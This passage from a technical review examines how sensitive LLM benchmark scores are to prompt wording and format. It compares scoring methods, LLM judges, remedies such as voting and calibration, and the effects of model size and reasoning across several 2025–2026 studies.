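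A comparison with *Brittlebench* supports this explanation. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU with Kostić and colleagues' synonyms, but only 0.8 on average over six benchmarks, including MMLU, when GPT-4o reworded the questions for *Brittlebench*. Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.1 points with the synonyms and gained 2.7 with the rewordings. For *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues had people rate the paraphrases, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Kostić and colleagues report no such check, so the two studies may measure very different things even though both test changes of vocabulary.

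*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found a similar pattern when a model graded students' answers. Paraphrases did almost no harm, and synonyms did more harm than typos, partly because some synonyms changed the meaning.

A perturbation can lower accuracy a lot without changing the ranking much. Synonyms lowered MMLU scores the most, but only about 1% of the 253 pairs of models changed order. Changes of sentence structure lowered SQuAD scores by less than 3 points but reversed between 6% and 7% of the pairs.

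### Choosing perturbations for a test

The next table gives results for methods that researchers have tested on more than one kind of perturbation, or that did well on one kind.

| Remedy | Layout | Typos in the instruction | Changed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | smaller spread on 6 of 8 models | no result | hardly any change in spread on one task |
| Ensembles | smaller spread on 4 of 8 models | drop 52% smaller | drop 25% smaller |
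| Iterative self-denoising, untrained | no result | drop 81% smaller | drop 28% smaller |
| Training on varied prompts | no consistent effect | no result | better worst-template scores on small models |

The empty cells in the table matter most. No study has compared Batch Calibration with self-denoising on either layout or typos, so Batch Calibration's success with layout is no reason to choose it over self-denoising for users who make typos. The ensemble row also combines two different methods. Even when Agrawal and colleagues tested the same methods on both typos and replaced words, the ranking changed between the two.

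A developer choosing a remedy should therefore start with the prompt changes that occur in the product. If the company writes the instruction and customers write the questions, the test should leave the instruction alone and add typos to the questions at the rate found in real messages. A random sample of such changes will estimate the typical loss. If attackers are a concern, the developer also needs a set of inputs found by searching for failures. That search should run with the remedy switched on, because otherwise it only finds inputs that defeat the unprotected model.

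People should check a sample of the changed questions, including the answer options. *LANTERN* (2026) reports large losses after replacing the correct option with "None of these", but the replacement changes what the model has to work out, so the losses are not evidence of prompt sensitivity.

Researchers should report results separately for each kind of perturbation, because an average depends on the mix they happened to include. If a method involves training, they should keep at least one kind of perturbation out of the training data and use it only for testing, because a model that has learned to handle typos and synonyms might still fail when a question has quotation marks around it.

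## How much of the measured sensitivity comes from the way answers are scored?

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring rather than the model. A model may word the same correct answer differently under two templates, and a rigid scorer may accept only one version. Across 12 templates, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% under a conventional scoring rule, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an LLM judge (a second language model) compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was half a point.

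The study tests four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o wrote the prompt templates by paraphrasing existing ones. The new templates differ in wording, in how they label the options and in how they ask for the answer. The judge, also Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched.

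The conventional scoring rule depended on the benchmark. The three multiple-choice tests used probability ranking, which was only possible for the open models. NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories, used word overlap (F1). For MATH, a program extracted the final answer and checked whether it was mathematically equal to the correct one. The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, has no such rule, so only the judge scored it.

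The table shows how well model rankings agreed between templates, measured by average rank correlation. Each row uses the same models for both scoring methods.

| Benchmark | Models | Conventional rule | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
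| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The judge made rankings much steadier on four of the five benchmarks, but rankings on GPQA still changed a lot, with a correlation of 0.50. For comparison, with four models the correlation is 0.8 if two neighbours swap places and 0.4 if the top model falls to third. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 for GPQA with all seven models, which is probably higher because the three commercial models stay near the top under every template.

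MATH is the exception because its conventional scoring rule was already good. That rule, a carefully written program, gave rankings as stable as those from the language-model judge. The benefit of using a judge therefore comes from recognising equivalent answers, which doesn't always require a language model.

Hua and colleagues write that Gemma's accuracy on ARC-Challenge still had a range of 0.17 under the judge, with a standard deviation of 0.005, but these figures can't both be right. Twelve scores with a range of 17 points have a standard deviation of at least 3.6 points, even if ten of them lie exactly in the middle. A separate table confirms the half-point deviation, so the range is probably a misprint for 0.017, or 1.7 points. That would be close to the 1.6-point range expected for twelve normally distributed scores with that deviation.

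### Steady averages, changing answers

Three students also marked a sample of the answers by hand. For each benchmark, the sample contained one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The next table shows the share of questions that the model got right under every template or wrong under every template.

| Benchmark | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
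| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates hardly affect correctness. But on 27% of the questions, and on almost half of those from GPQA, at least one template changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. Rigid scoring can't explain these changes, because people marked the answers, and random sampling can't either, because the models used greedy decoding. On MATH, the solved examples also changed with the template, so the wording may not have caused all of the changes there.

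The 27% overstates how often a user would notice a difference, since one deviating template out of 12 is enough to count. The published agreement statistic, Fleiss' κ, allows a fairer estimate. It equals 1 minus the ratio of actual to chance disagreement. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma was right about 90% of the time, so two templates would disagree by chance on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of questions. With a κ of 0.77, they actually disagreed on about 4%. On GPQA, κ was 0.67, so they disagreed on 14% to 16% of questions if Gemma's accuracy was between 30% and 50%.

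So switching between two templates typically changes the result on about 4% of the ARC-Challenge questions, while average accuracy varies by only half a point. The prompt effect measures this kind of instability, but spread misses it. The judge's results therefore support the claim that scoring caused most of the variation in average scores but that some answers really did change, which is narrower than the title suggests.

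### Is probability ranking steady or not?

Seleznyov and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They compared probability ranking with greedy decoding, where a written answer had to match the correct one exactly after some clean-up. Probability ranking was steadier for all eight models. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.55 ± 0.32 with written answers and 0.66 ± 0.03 with probability ranking. The figures after the ± are two standard deviations, so the table below halves them for comparison with those of Hua and colleagues.

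| Model | Written answers: accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Probability ranking: accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48 | 14 | 58 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 | 16 | 66 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 5.5 | 63 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46 | 5.5 | 46 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56 | 6.5 | 57 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 49 | 6 | 55 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59 | 6 | 61 | 4 |
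| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63 | 7 | 67 | 2 |

Both studies tested Gemma 2 9B, which makes the apparent contradiction easy to locate:

| Standard deviation for Gemma 2 9B (points) | Probability ranking | Written answer, exact match | Written answer, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seleznyov and colleagues, 52 tasks | 1.5 | 16 | not tested |
| Hua and colleagues, ARC-Challenge | 28 | not tested | 0.5 |

The results for written answers are consistent. Exact match rejects correct answers in unexpected wording, and a judge accepts most of them. The results for probability ranking conflict, with scores varying very little across prompts in one study and a great deal in the other.

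The prompts probably explain this. Seleznyov and colleagues' prompts include two solved examples, which show the model that it should give only the answer. Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice templates contain no solved examples, and five of the 12 ask for a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option" followed by the choice. If the researcher compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" right after such a prompt, a model that follows the instruction gives most of its probability to "I". The four letters share the small remainder, and their relative probabilities may be a poor guide to the option the model would go on to name.

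The measured standard deviation of 28 points fits this explanation. If three templates scored 25%, the rate for blind guessing, and the other nine scored 90%, the standard deviation would be 29 points. If the scores were spread evenly between 25% and 90%, it would be only about 21. Hua and colleagues don't list the score for each template, so this explanation remains a guess.

Probability ranking also depends on settings that are easy to overlook, such as whether the space before an answer letter is part of the same token as the letter. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2025) reports that this choice can change the ranking of models, and recommends keeping the space and the letter in one token.

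Seleznyov and colleagues advise using probability ranking where possible. This is sensible for a test with solved examples and listed options, but chatbot users read the model's text rather than its probabilities. The advice also doesn't extend to long answers. On the mathematics problems from their later poster, the model determined which way of choosing the next word was less sensitive to format, and one way could be twice as sensitive as the other.

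### What the model knows, writes and gets credit for

Suppose a story says that a war lasted half a century, and the correct answer on file is "50 years". A model writes "50 years" under one template and "Fifty years" under another. It knows the answer both times, and both written answers are right. (The war is invented, but the pair of answers comes from Hua and colleagues.)

| Scorer | "50 years" | "Fifty years" |
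|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| A correct LLM judge | 1 | 1 |

Exact match turns a harmless difference in writing into a difference in accuracy. For a whole test, let k be the share of written answers that are right, c the share of right answers that the scorer accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured accuracy is then:

score = k · c + (1 − k) · f

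Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right under each of two templates, and the scorer rejects all wrong answers. (The numbers in this example and the next are invented.) If the scorer accepts 95% of the right answers under the first template but only 60% under the second, the scores are 66.5% and 42%. The spread is 24.5 points, although the model answers equally well under both templates.

Scoring errors can also hide real sensitivity. Suppose the scorer accepts a share c of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and both shares are the same under two templates. If the true accuracies are k₁ and k₂, the difference between the scores is (k₁ − k₂) · (c − f). With a judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, a real difference of 10 points would be measured as 8. A small spread under a lenient judge is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the same spread under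 an accurate one.

#### How much a strict scorer can reject

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when their answers are scored by pattern matching. They told 36 open models to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, scored the responses by fixed rules, and compared these scores with an LLM judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with people on 97.5% of 3,212 checks. The table gives some of the largest losses, in accuracy points.

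| Model and task | Total loss | No answer found | Answer found but marked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, finding an answer in a passage | 28.7 | 0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 |

Llama often lost points because it didn't write its answer in the required form. Gemma followed the form but tended to write too much after "Final answer:", so its text overlapped too little with the short reference answer. A better extraction rule would therefore help only Llama.

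On the multiple-choice tasks, Gemma 3 27B lost nothing, while the scoring rules alone moved Qwen3 32B down about 18 places among the 36 models. These losses were measured under one prompt, so they are not measures of prompt sensitivity. But they show that a score could move by 20 points or more, with no change in what the model knows, if changing the template affects how often the model answers in the accepted form.

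### Giving each answer its best wording

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, approached this problem by training models that should know the same things. They trained English and Spanish models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same documents, machine-translated for the Spanish models. They also built a separate tokenizer for each language so that both needed about the same number of tokens. If an English model still scores higher than its Spanish counterpart, the test itself is a likely cause.

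The standard rule in these tests is probability ranking, with one wording for each option. ParaEval, the alternative that Janeiro and colleagues propose, also scores up to five paraphrases of every option and keeps the highest result:

ŷ = argmax over i of maxⱼ log P(aᵢⱼ | q)

Here q is the question and aᵢⱼ is the j-th wording of option i. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases for the main tests. Paraphrases from two other models also narrowed the gaps in most cases.

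For example, on a question about identifying minerals, the smallest English model assigned the correct option, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", a log-probability of −28.9, lower than the −11.6 for the wrong option "Weigh the mineral". But the usual name for the correct procedure, "Streak test", scored −10.6, higher than every wording of the wrong options. The short name was about 90 million times as probable under the model as the description.

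The table shows some of the gaps between the matched models, in accuracy points. The last row compares two English models, one of which was trained on text that had been translated into Spanish and back. This comparison removes the difference in language and leaves mainly the difference in wording.

| Models and test | Gap, standard rule | Gap, ParaEval |
|---|---|---|
| English minus Spanish, 1B, ARC-Easy | 2.3 | 0.3 |
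| English minus Spanish, 3B, MMLU | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| English minus Spanish, 8B, HellaSwag | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Original minus back-translated English, 1B, HellaSwag | 4.4 | −1.3 |

Most of each gap disappeared, although in the last row ParaEval overcorrected and put the other model ahead. The result also depends on how the scoring handles answer length. When Janeiro and colleagues divided the log-probabilities by length, the gap between the 1B models on ARC-Easy fell only from 4.3 to 2.5 points. For finished models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, the gaps between English and Spanish mostly shrank by 1 or 2 points. For example, Llama 3.1 70B's gap on ARC-Challenge fell from 7.3 to 6.3 points. Those models probably learned different things in the two languages, so part of the remaining gap may be real.

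#### Why this measures knowledge and not robustness

Taking the maximum tests whether the model gives the right answer a high probability in at least one wording, whereas robustness requires a high probability in every wording. In the mineral example, the model gets full credit for recognising "Streak test", although it fails when the option describes the same procedure in everyday words.

Averaging over the wordings would come closer to measuring robustness, and it gives very different results. The average scores of the English and Spanish models on the ARC tests differed by 4 to 6 points, a larger gap than under the standard rule. ParaEval therefore shows that a model can have learned an answer and still be sensitive to its wording, not that the sensitivity is gone. It also varies only the answer options, so it can't correct for changes to the instruction or the question.

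The maximum is imperfect even as a measure of knowledge. On ARC-Easy, it corrected 102 of the smallest English model's wrong answers but made 149 of its correct answers wrong. In one question, the correct answer, "They slow down", originally scored 2.6 higher than "They speed up". With paraphrases, "Their speed increases" scored 0.1 higher than "Their speed decreases". Janeiro and colleagues suggest that the model's original success may have depended on lucky wording, but a 0.1 difference could easily depend on the choice of paraphrases.

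### Errors made by LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model with a prompt, so it can introduce variation as well as remove it. In Hua and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across templates when GPT-4o-mini judged its answers, but 2.0 points when it judged its own. One template on which the judge rejected an extra 7% of the answers would be enough to cause this. For the other six models, the two judges gave almost the same results.

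The wording of the judge's prompt can also affect its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts on ten questions, with 20 trials each, and the majority verdict changed for several questions. The test was too small to estimate how often this happens. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), rankings of solutions to research-level mathematics problems hardly depended on the judge's prompt, with correlations of about 0.96. But each score was an average over 64 calls to the judge, which would be expensive for a benchmark with thousands of answers and 12 templates.

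A judge may also ignore the reference answer it is given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the new references. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. It often rejected answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5 lost less than 3 percentage points on each of the four datasets. Real benchmarks contain far fewer wrong references, so the harm should usually be much smaller. It would be greatest for questions whose answers have changed since the judge was trained.

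Studies disagree about whether judges are too strict or too lenient. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found 66 wrongly rejected answers and only 5 wrongly accepted ones among 624, mostly because the list of correct answers was incomplete. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that judges are often better at confirming right answers than at spotting wrong ones. For a study of prompt sensitivity, the main danger is an error rate that changes with the template. An incomplete list of correct answers could cause this if one template leads the model to use a synonym that isn't on the list.

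A judge's agreement with people needs checking for each type of task. In Hua and colleagues' sample, the judge agreed perfectly with the students on OpenbookQA (a κ of 1.00) but much less on NarrativeQA (0.67). The students also agreed less with each other on NarrativeQA (0.69), so the questions may be partly responsible.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a cheaper alternative, a classifier with 210 million parameters, on about a million answers labelled by an LLM judge. On MATH, it agreed with the judge's labels on 93.7% of answers, compared with 73.3% for pattern matching. Since the same judge labelled both the training and test answers, the classifier may have learned the judge's mistakes, and repeating them would raise its measured agreement.

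### Is a remedy making the model steadier or only easier to score?

If a test uses exact match, a remedy can reduce the spread just by teaching the model to write answers in the expected form. In the earlier example, where 70% of the answers were right under both templates, fine-tuning could do this by teaching the model to write only the label.

| Accuracy (%, invented) | Template 1 | Template 2 | Spread (points) |
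|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, exact match | 66.5 | 42 | 24.5 |
| After fine-tuning, exact match | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Before fine-tuning, correct judge | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| After fine-tuning, correct judge | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Fine-tuning appears to eliminate the sensitivity when answers are scored by exact match, but it has no effect when the judge scores them, because the model answers the same questions correctly as before. Something similar may have happened with Sadrieh's Prompt-TIES, which made the small models' written answers much steadier but had little effect under probability ranking.

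The gain is still useful if a program has to read the answers. Software written to accept "2" will fail on "Venus is closer", so exact match is the right scorer for such software. The two replies are equally good for a person reading them, so the remedy doesn't help that person.

Batch Calibration is well suited to tests that score answers by ranking their probabilities. Its smaller spread on six of eight models doesn't show that a chatbot's written answers would become steadier, because the method never changes what the model writes.

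A fair comparison would save every method's written answers on each template and score them both by exact match and with an LLM judge. It would also have people mark a sample from each template, because the judge can do badly on one template even when its overall agreement with people is high. If a method's advantage under exact match disappears under the judge and the human marks, the method has mainly changed how the model presents its answers. Seleznyov and colleagues didn't use an LLM judge, so nobody knows how their ranking of the methods would change with one.

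## Are the strongest models still sensitive, and what helps when only their text is visible?

The eight models in the main comparison have at most 9 billion parameters. In August 2025, Seleznyov and colleagues also published a smaller test of two much stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the open Chinese model DeepSeek V3. To limit the cost, they used only 10 of the 52 tasks. Those 10 cover mathematics, reading comprehension, counting words that contain a given letter, and recognising racial stereotypes.

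The average spread with few-shot prompting was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, against 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B on the same tasks. GPT-4.1's spread was a sixth of Qwen's even though their accuracies were similar (62.4% and 60.5%), so its steadiness didn't come just from getting almost everything right. On some tasks, however, the stronger models' spread still reached 8 to 10 points.

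Seleznyov and colleagues don't say whether they scored all four models the same way. If they used written answers for the two strong models and probability ranking for the others, the comparison probably understates the difference in format sensitivity between the two groups, because written answers varied more with format in the main test.

### What can a user do without probabilities?

A customer who sees only a model's text can't use Batch Calibration, Sensitivity-Aware Decoding or ordinary Template Ensembles, since all three need the probabilities of the answer options. Fine-tuning requires either the weights or the provider's fine-tuning service, which usually gives customers little control over the training method and settings. They may be unable to add a consistency loss, for example. Training a large model can also be expensive.

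That leaves methods that change the prompt or combine written answers. Self-denoising needs only text, but it repairs damaged wording and may do little about layout. Seleznyov and colleagues instead adapted Template Ensembles. The user asks the same question in several formats and takes the most frequent answer:

ŷ = the option y that appears most often among y₁, y₂, … y_N

Here yⱼ is the model's written answer under format j. The invented example below uses the planet question again. Venus is correct.

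| Format | Probability of Venus (%) | Probability of Mars (%) | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | Venus |
| 2 | 58 | 42 | Venus |
| 3 | 62 | 38 | Venus |
| 4 | 55 | 45 | Venus |
| 5 | 3 | 97 | Mars |
| **Average** | **49.6** | **50.4** | **Mars** |
| **Vote** | | | **Venus, 4 to 1** |

Format 5 spoils the average but counts only once in the vote, however confident the model is under it.

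Because the vote ignores confidence, it picks the wrong answer when most formats narrowly favour that answer, even if the others strongly favour the right one. With three or more options, five votes can also end in a tie, so the user needs a tie-breaking rule.

### How well did voting work?

| | GPT-4.1, one format | GPT-4.1, vote | DeepSeek V3, one format | DeepSeek V3, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
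| Accuracy (%) | 62.4 | 62.5 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Spread (points) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

Spread fell in 19 of the 20 model-task combinations, and by at least 44% in 9 of them. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of 19 or more falls would be about 1 in 50,000, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain. The size is less certain because the ensembles may have shared formats.

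Accuracy held steady with voting on the strong models, whereas averaging probabilities had lowered it on the small ones. Seleznyov and colleagues attribute the difference to voting being less affected by bad formats. That is plausible, but they tried voting only on the two strong models and averaging only on the eight small ones, so the difference may instead reflect the strong models having fewer bad formats.

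By the rough estimate given earlier, five formats with independent errors would reduce the standard deviation to 1/√5, or 45%, of its original size. It fell to about 50% for GPT-4.1 and 60% for DeepSeek V3. Because the published figures are rounded, the true value for GPT-4.1 could be between 43% and 58%, which is consistent with the estimate. The reduction for DeepSeek V3 was smaller than estimated even after allowing for rounding. A correlation of 0.2 between the formats' errors would explain the 60%.

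Voting over five answers also reduces the random variation between runs of the same prompt, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with format. Repeating one format five times would show how much, but Seleznyov and colleagues don't report such a control. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, took five answers to the same prompt from each of eight reasoning models, on questions from the American law school admission test. Voting made no meaningful difference to accuracy, but Ku did not measure whether it reduced the spread across prompts.

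Voting over five formats takes five calls per question. The user can send the calls at the same time to avoid a fivefold wait, but still has to pay for all five. For GPT-4.1, voting reduced the typical variation by half a point and raised accuracy by a tenth of a point, which few users would pay for. The cost is easier to justify on a task with a spread of 10 points, where a 44% reduction would leave 5.6. On their poster, Seleznyov and colleagues recommend voting when robustness is critical.

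### Are larger models steadier?

Seleznyov and colleagues conclude that scaling improves robustness. Romanou and colleagues dispute this in *Brittlebench*, describing frontier models' sensitivity as similar in kind to that of smaller open models.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of perturbations. The padding changes in *Brittlebench*, such as blank lines around the prompt, most resemble a new layout. They lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 by less than 2 points each and those of every open model by more than 5, which agrees with the 2025 result. The differences between models were much smaller for typos and other damaged words, which Seleznyov and colleagues did not test.

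Model size appears to help somewhat even in the overall averages in *Brittlebench*. Across the four kinds of perturbation, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 11.5 points and the 70B version lost 5.7. Claude Opus 4.5 lost the least of the eight models. The pattern was less regular in the Qwen3 family, where the 4B model lost 4.6 points, the 8B model 6.6 and the 32B model 3.6.

How sensitive a model looks can also depend on the test. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that paraphrasing lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 94.0% to 89.7% in one test. That 4.3-point loss is larger than the model's average spread of 3.2 points across ten layouts, although the tasks were different.

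Results also depend on the test settings. Every prompt in the 2025 test contained two solved examples, but the main figures in *Brittlebench* come from prompts without any. According to *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), adding the first solved example to a prompt substantially reduces sensitivity. Romanou and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which they acknowledge gives only a lower bound on its performance.

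#### Comparing models of the same family

Neither study isolates the effect of size. GPT-4.1 differs from Llama 3.1 8B in its developer, training data and age, and OpenAI has not published how large it is. Comparing models of one family removes some of these differences, and recent studies allow this on three kinds of task:

- Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models puzzles about the order of people in a line. They stated the same facts in two ways, such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is behind Amy", and checked whether the answer stayed the same.
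- *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) varied the prompt format of questions about images.
- Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (RoboRMBench)*, asked models to score a robot's progress from 1 to 5. They kept the robot's behaviour the same and reworded its goal, then counted how often one wording produced a failing score and another a passing one.

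| Test | Smaller model | Larger model | Steadier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order puzzles, same answer to both wordings (%) | GPT-4.1-mini: 72.5 | GPT-4.1: 87.9 | larger |
| Order puzzles, same answer to both wordings (%) | Qwen3.5-9B: 57.3 | Qwen3.5-27B: 72.1 | larger |
| Image questions, variation in accuracy (points) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 7.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B: 2.6 | larger |
| Image questions, variation in accuracy (points) | smaller Gemma 3: 3.9 | Gemma 3 27B: 5.9 | smaller |
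| Robot scores, contradictions (%) | Gemma 3 12B: 20.7 | Gemma 3 27B: 32.1 | smaller |
| Robot scores, contradictions (%) | Qwen3-VL 32B: 19.3 | Qwen3-VL 235B: 25.7 | smaller |

The robot figures are for the rewordings furthest from the original, which turn an action into a desired result or the reverse. Larger models were less sensitive in both text comparisons but in only one of the four that involved images. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity* also found that larger models in a series were less sensitive. But mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were generally more sensitive than ordinary models of the same family, so the total number of parameters is an unreliable guide to sensitivity.

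#### Does a stronger model have more to lose?

*A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) reports that the most capable of three models was the most sensitive to prompt format. The models had to calculate how electricity flows through a network. Switching from one format to another raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error by 73% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 13%. The weakest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave poor answers under every format.

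The ranking depends on using percentages, which can mislead here much as they do in the performance drop rate. Gemini's 73% rise was from 0.257 to 0.445, a difference of 0.19. GPT-3.5 Turbo's error ranged from 1.82 to 2.89 across formats, a difference of 1.07.

The paraphrase test of GPT-4.1 has the same problem. GPT-4.1 lost 4.3 points, only a little more than the 3.3 points GPT-3.5 lost. But GPT-4.1 started with errors on 6.0% of questions, so its errors rose by 72%, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. The loss in points, not the percentage rise in errors, shows how many more answers will be wrong.

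### Does more reasoning help?

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and some let the user choose how much. Jiang and Zhai varied the amount for GPT-5.4, using puzzles with 4 to 1,024 people and 200 pairs of prompts at each length.

| Reasoning effort | Correct, original wording (%) | Correct, new wording (%) | Same answer to both (%) | Average reasoning tokens, original / new wording |
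|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 0 / 0 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 1,014 / 1,545 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 1,641 / 2,718 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 2,052 / 3,455 |

Most of the improvement came with low reasoning effort. The new wording took more reasoning than the original at every effort level, although it stated the same facts.

The improvement had limits. In a separate test with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort was right on 94% of the original prompts but only 65% of the reworded ones, and its two answers agreed on 67% of pairs. At low effort, agreement was 83%, but only because the model made more of the same mistakes under both wordings. Jiang and Zhai also presented the facts differently in this test, so length may not be the only cause.

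The gain on the shorter puzzles is much larger than in *Brittlebench*, where written reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's loss from damaged words by 0.4 points. The type of perturbation may explain the difference, since a model can work out that "Bob is behind Amy" means the same as "Amy is in front of Bob", but it can't reliably restore a missing word by reasoning.

Ku's results for reasoning models are also reassuring. The three prompts were a plain question, a detailed method with the persona of an expert teacher, and an order to reply with one letter only. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. For both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku showed that the true differences between prompts were smaller than 2 points. This is stronger evidence than similar scores alone, but both models were so close to 100% that the prompt had little room to matter. Ku did not repeat the test with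 reasoning switched off, so it is uncertain whether reasoning caused the stability.

The same study shows that small tests can mislead. On the 77 questions of one exam, a small reasoning model based on Llama 8B scored 53% with the plain prompt and 70% with the one-letter prompt, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2% and 62.7%.

For the robot scores, Jeung and colleagues found that neither larger size nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced contradictions. Reasoning sometimes increased them.

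### Wording checks on models from 2026

Most evidence on newer models comes from benchmarks built for other purposes, whose developers reworded some prompts to check their results. The effects of rewording range from very large to undetectable.

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) reports one of the largest differences between prompts. On a yes-or-no legal task, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time under a few-shot prompt and 45.5% of the time under a simpler one. The prompts differed in more than wording, and Simpson and colleagues work for a company that develops a competing system. Still, the result shows that solved examples don't always make a model steadier.

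In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to imagine a creature from another planet. The score, from 0 to 10, counts the features that differ from those of animals on Earth. Across five wordings of the prompt, Claude Opus 5.5's score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57, a gap of 2.8 points. The gap between the five commercial models under the basic prompt was smaller, with averages from 2.2 to 4.6. A ranking based on one wording could therefore be misleading, which is partly why they average over six different prompts. But this result is not prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, because a creative task has no correct answer and a slight change of wording may reasonably call for a different creature.

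*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on decisions such as whether to move a dog out of shallow water before rescuing an e-reader from the same water. In a check with 262 prompts, paraphrasing changed DeepSeek V4 Pro's result by about 3 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero.

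However, an average can stay steady while many individual decisions change. When given the same prompt four times, DeepSeek V4 Pro switched between the two actions on 35% of the prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 8%. Without repeated runs of each wording, many of these switches would look like effects of the wording, at least at the low reasoning settings that Li and colleagues used.

The source of the paraphrases can also affect the result. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on questions that Claude Opus 4.7 had reworded. It warns that this may have given the Claude model an advantage.

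### Has anyone compared the remedies on current models?

No published study appears to compare calibration, voting, instruction repair and fine-tuning on the strongest models of late 2026. The evidence for voting across formats comes mainly from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. The newest comparison of training methods, by Sadrieh and Štefánik, used open models with at most 8 billion parameters.

Jiang and Zhai come closest to such a comparison. They varied GPT-5.4's reasoning and also tested two kinds of training. Supervised LoRA fine-tuning carried over poorly to cases outside the training data. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it what to write, carried over better but left many failures.

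Jeung and colleagues found that a small specialised model can be more consistent than a large general one. Under the most different rewordings, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to score robots contradicted itself on 9% of the robot recordings, compared with 30% for GPT-5.1 and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The small model was also more accurate, but it had an advantage because the group that trained it also built the dataset the recordings came from. A company with enough labelled examples could try the same approach, but it would need to train a separate model for each kind of task.

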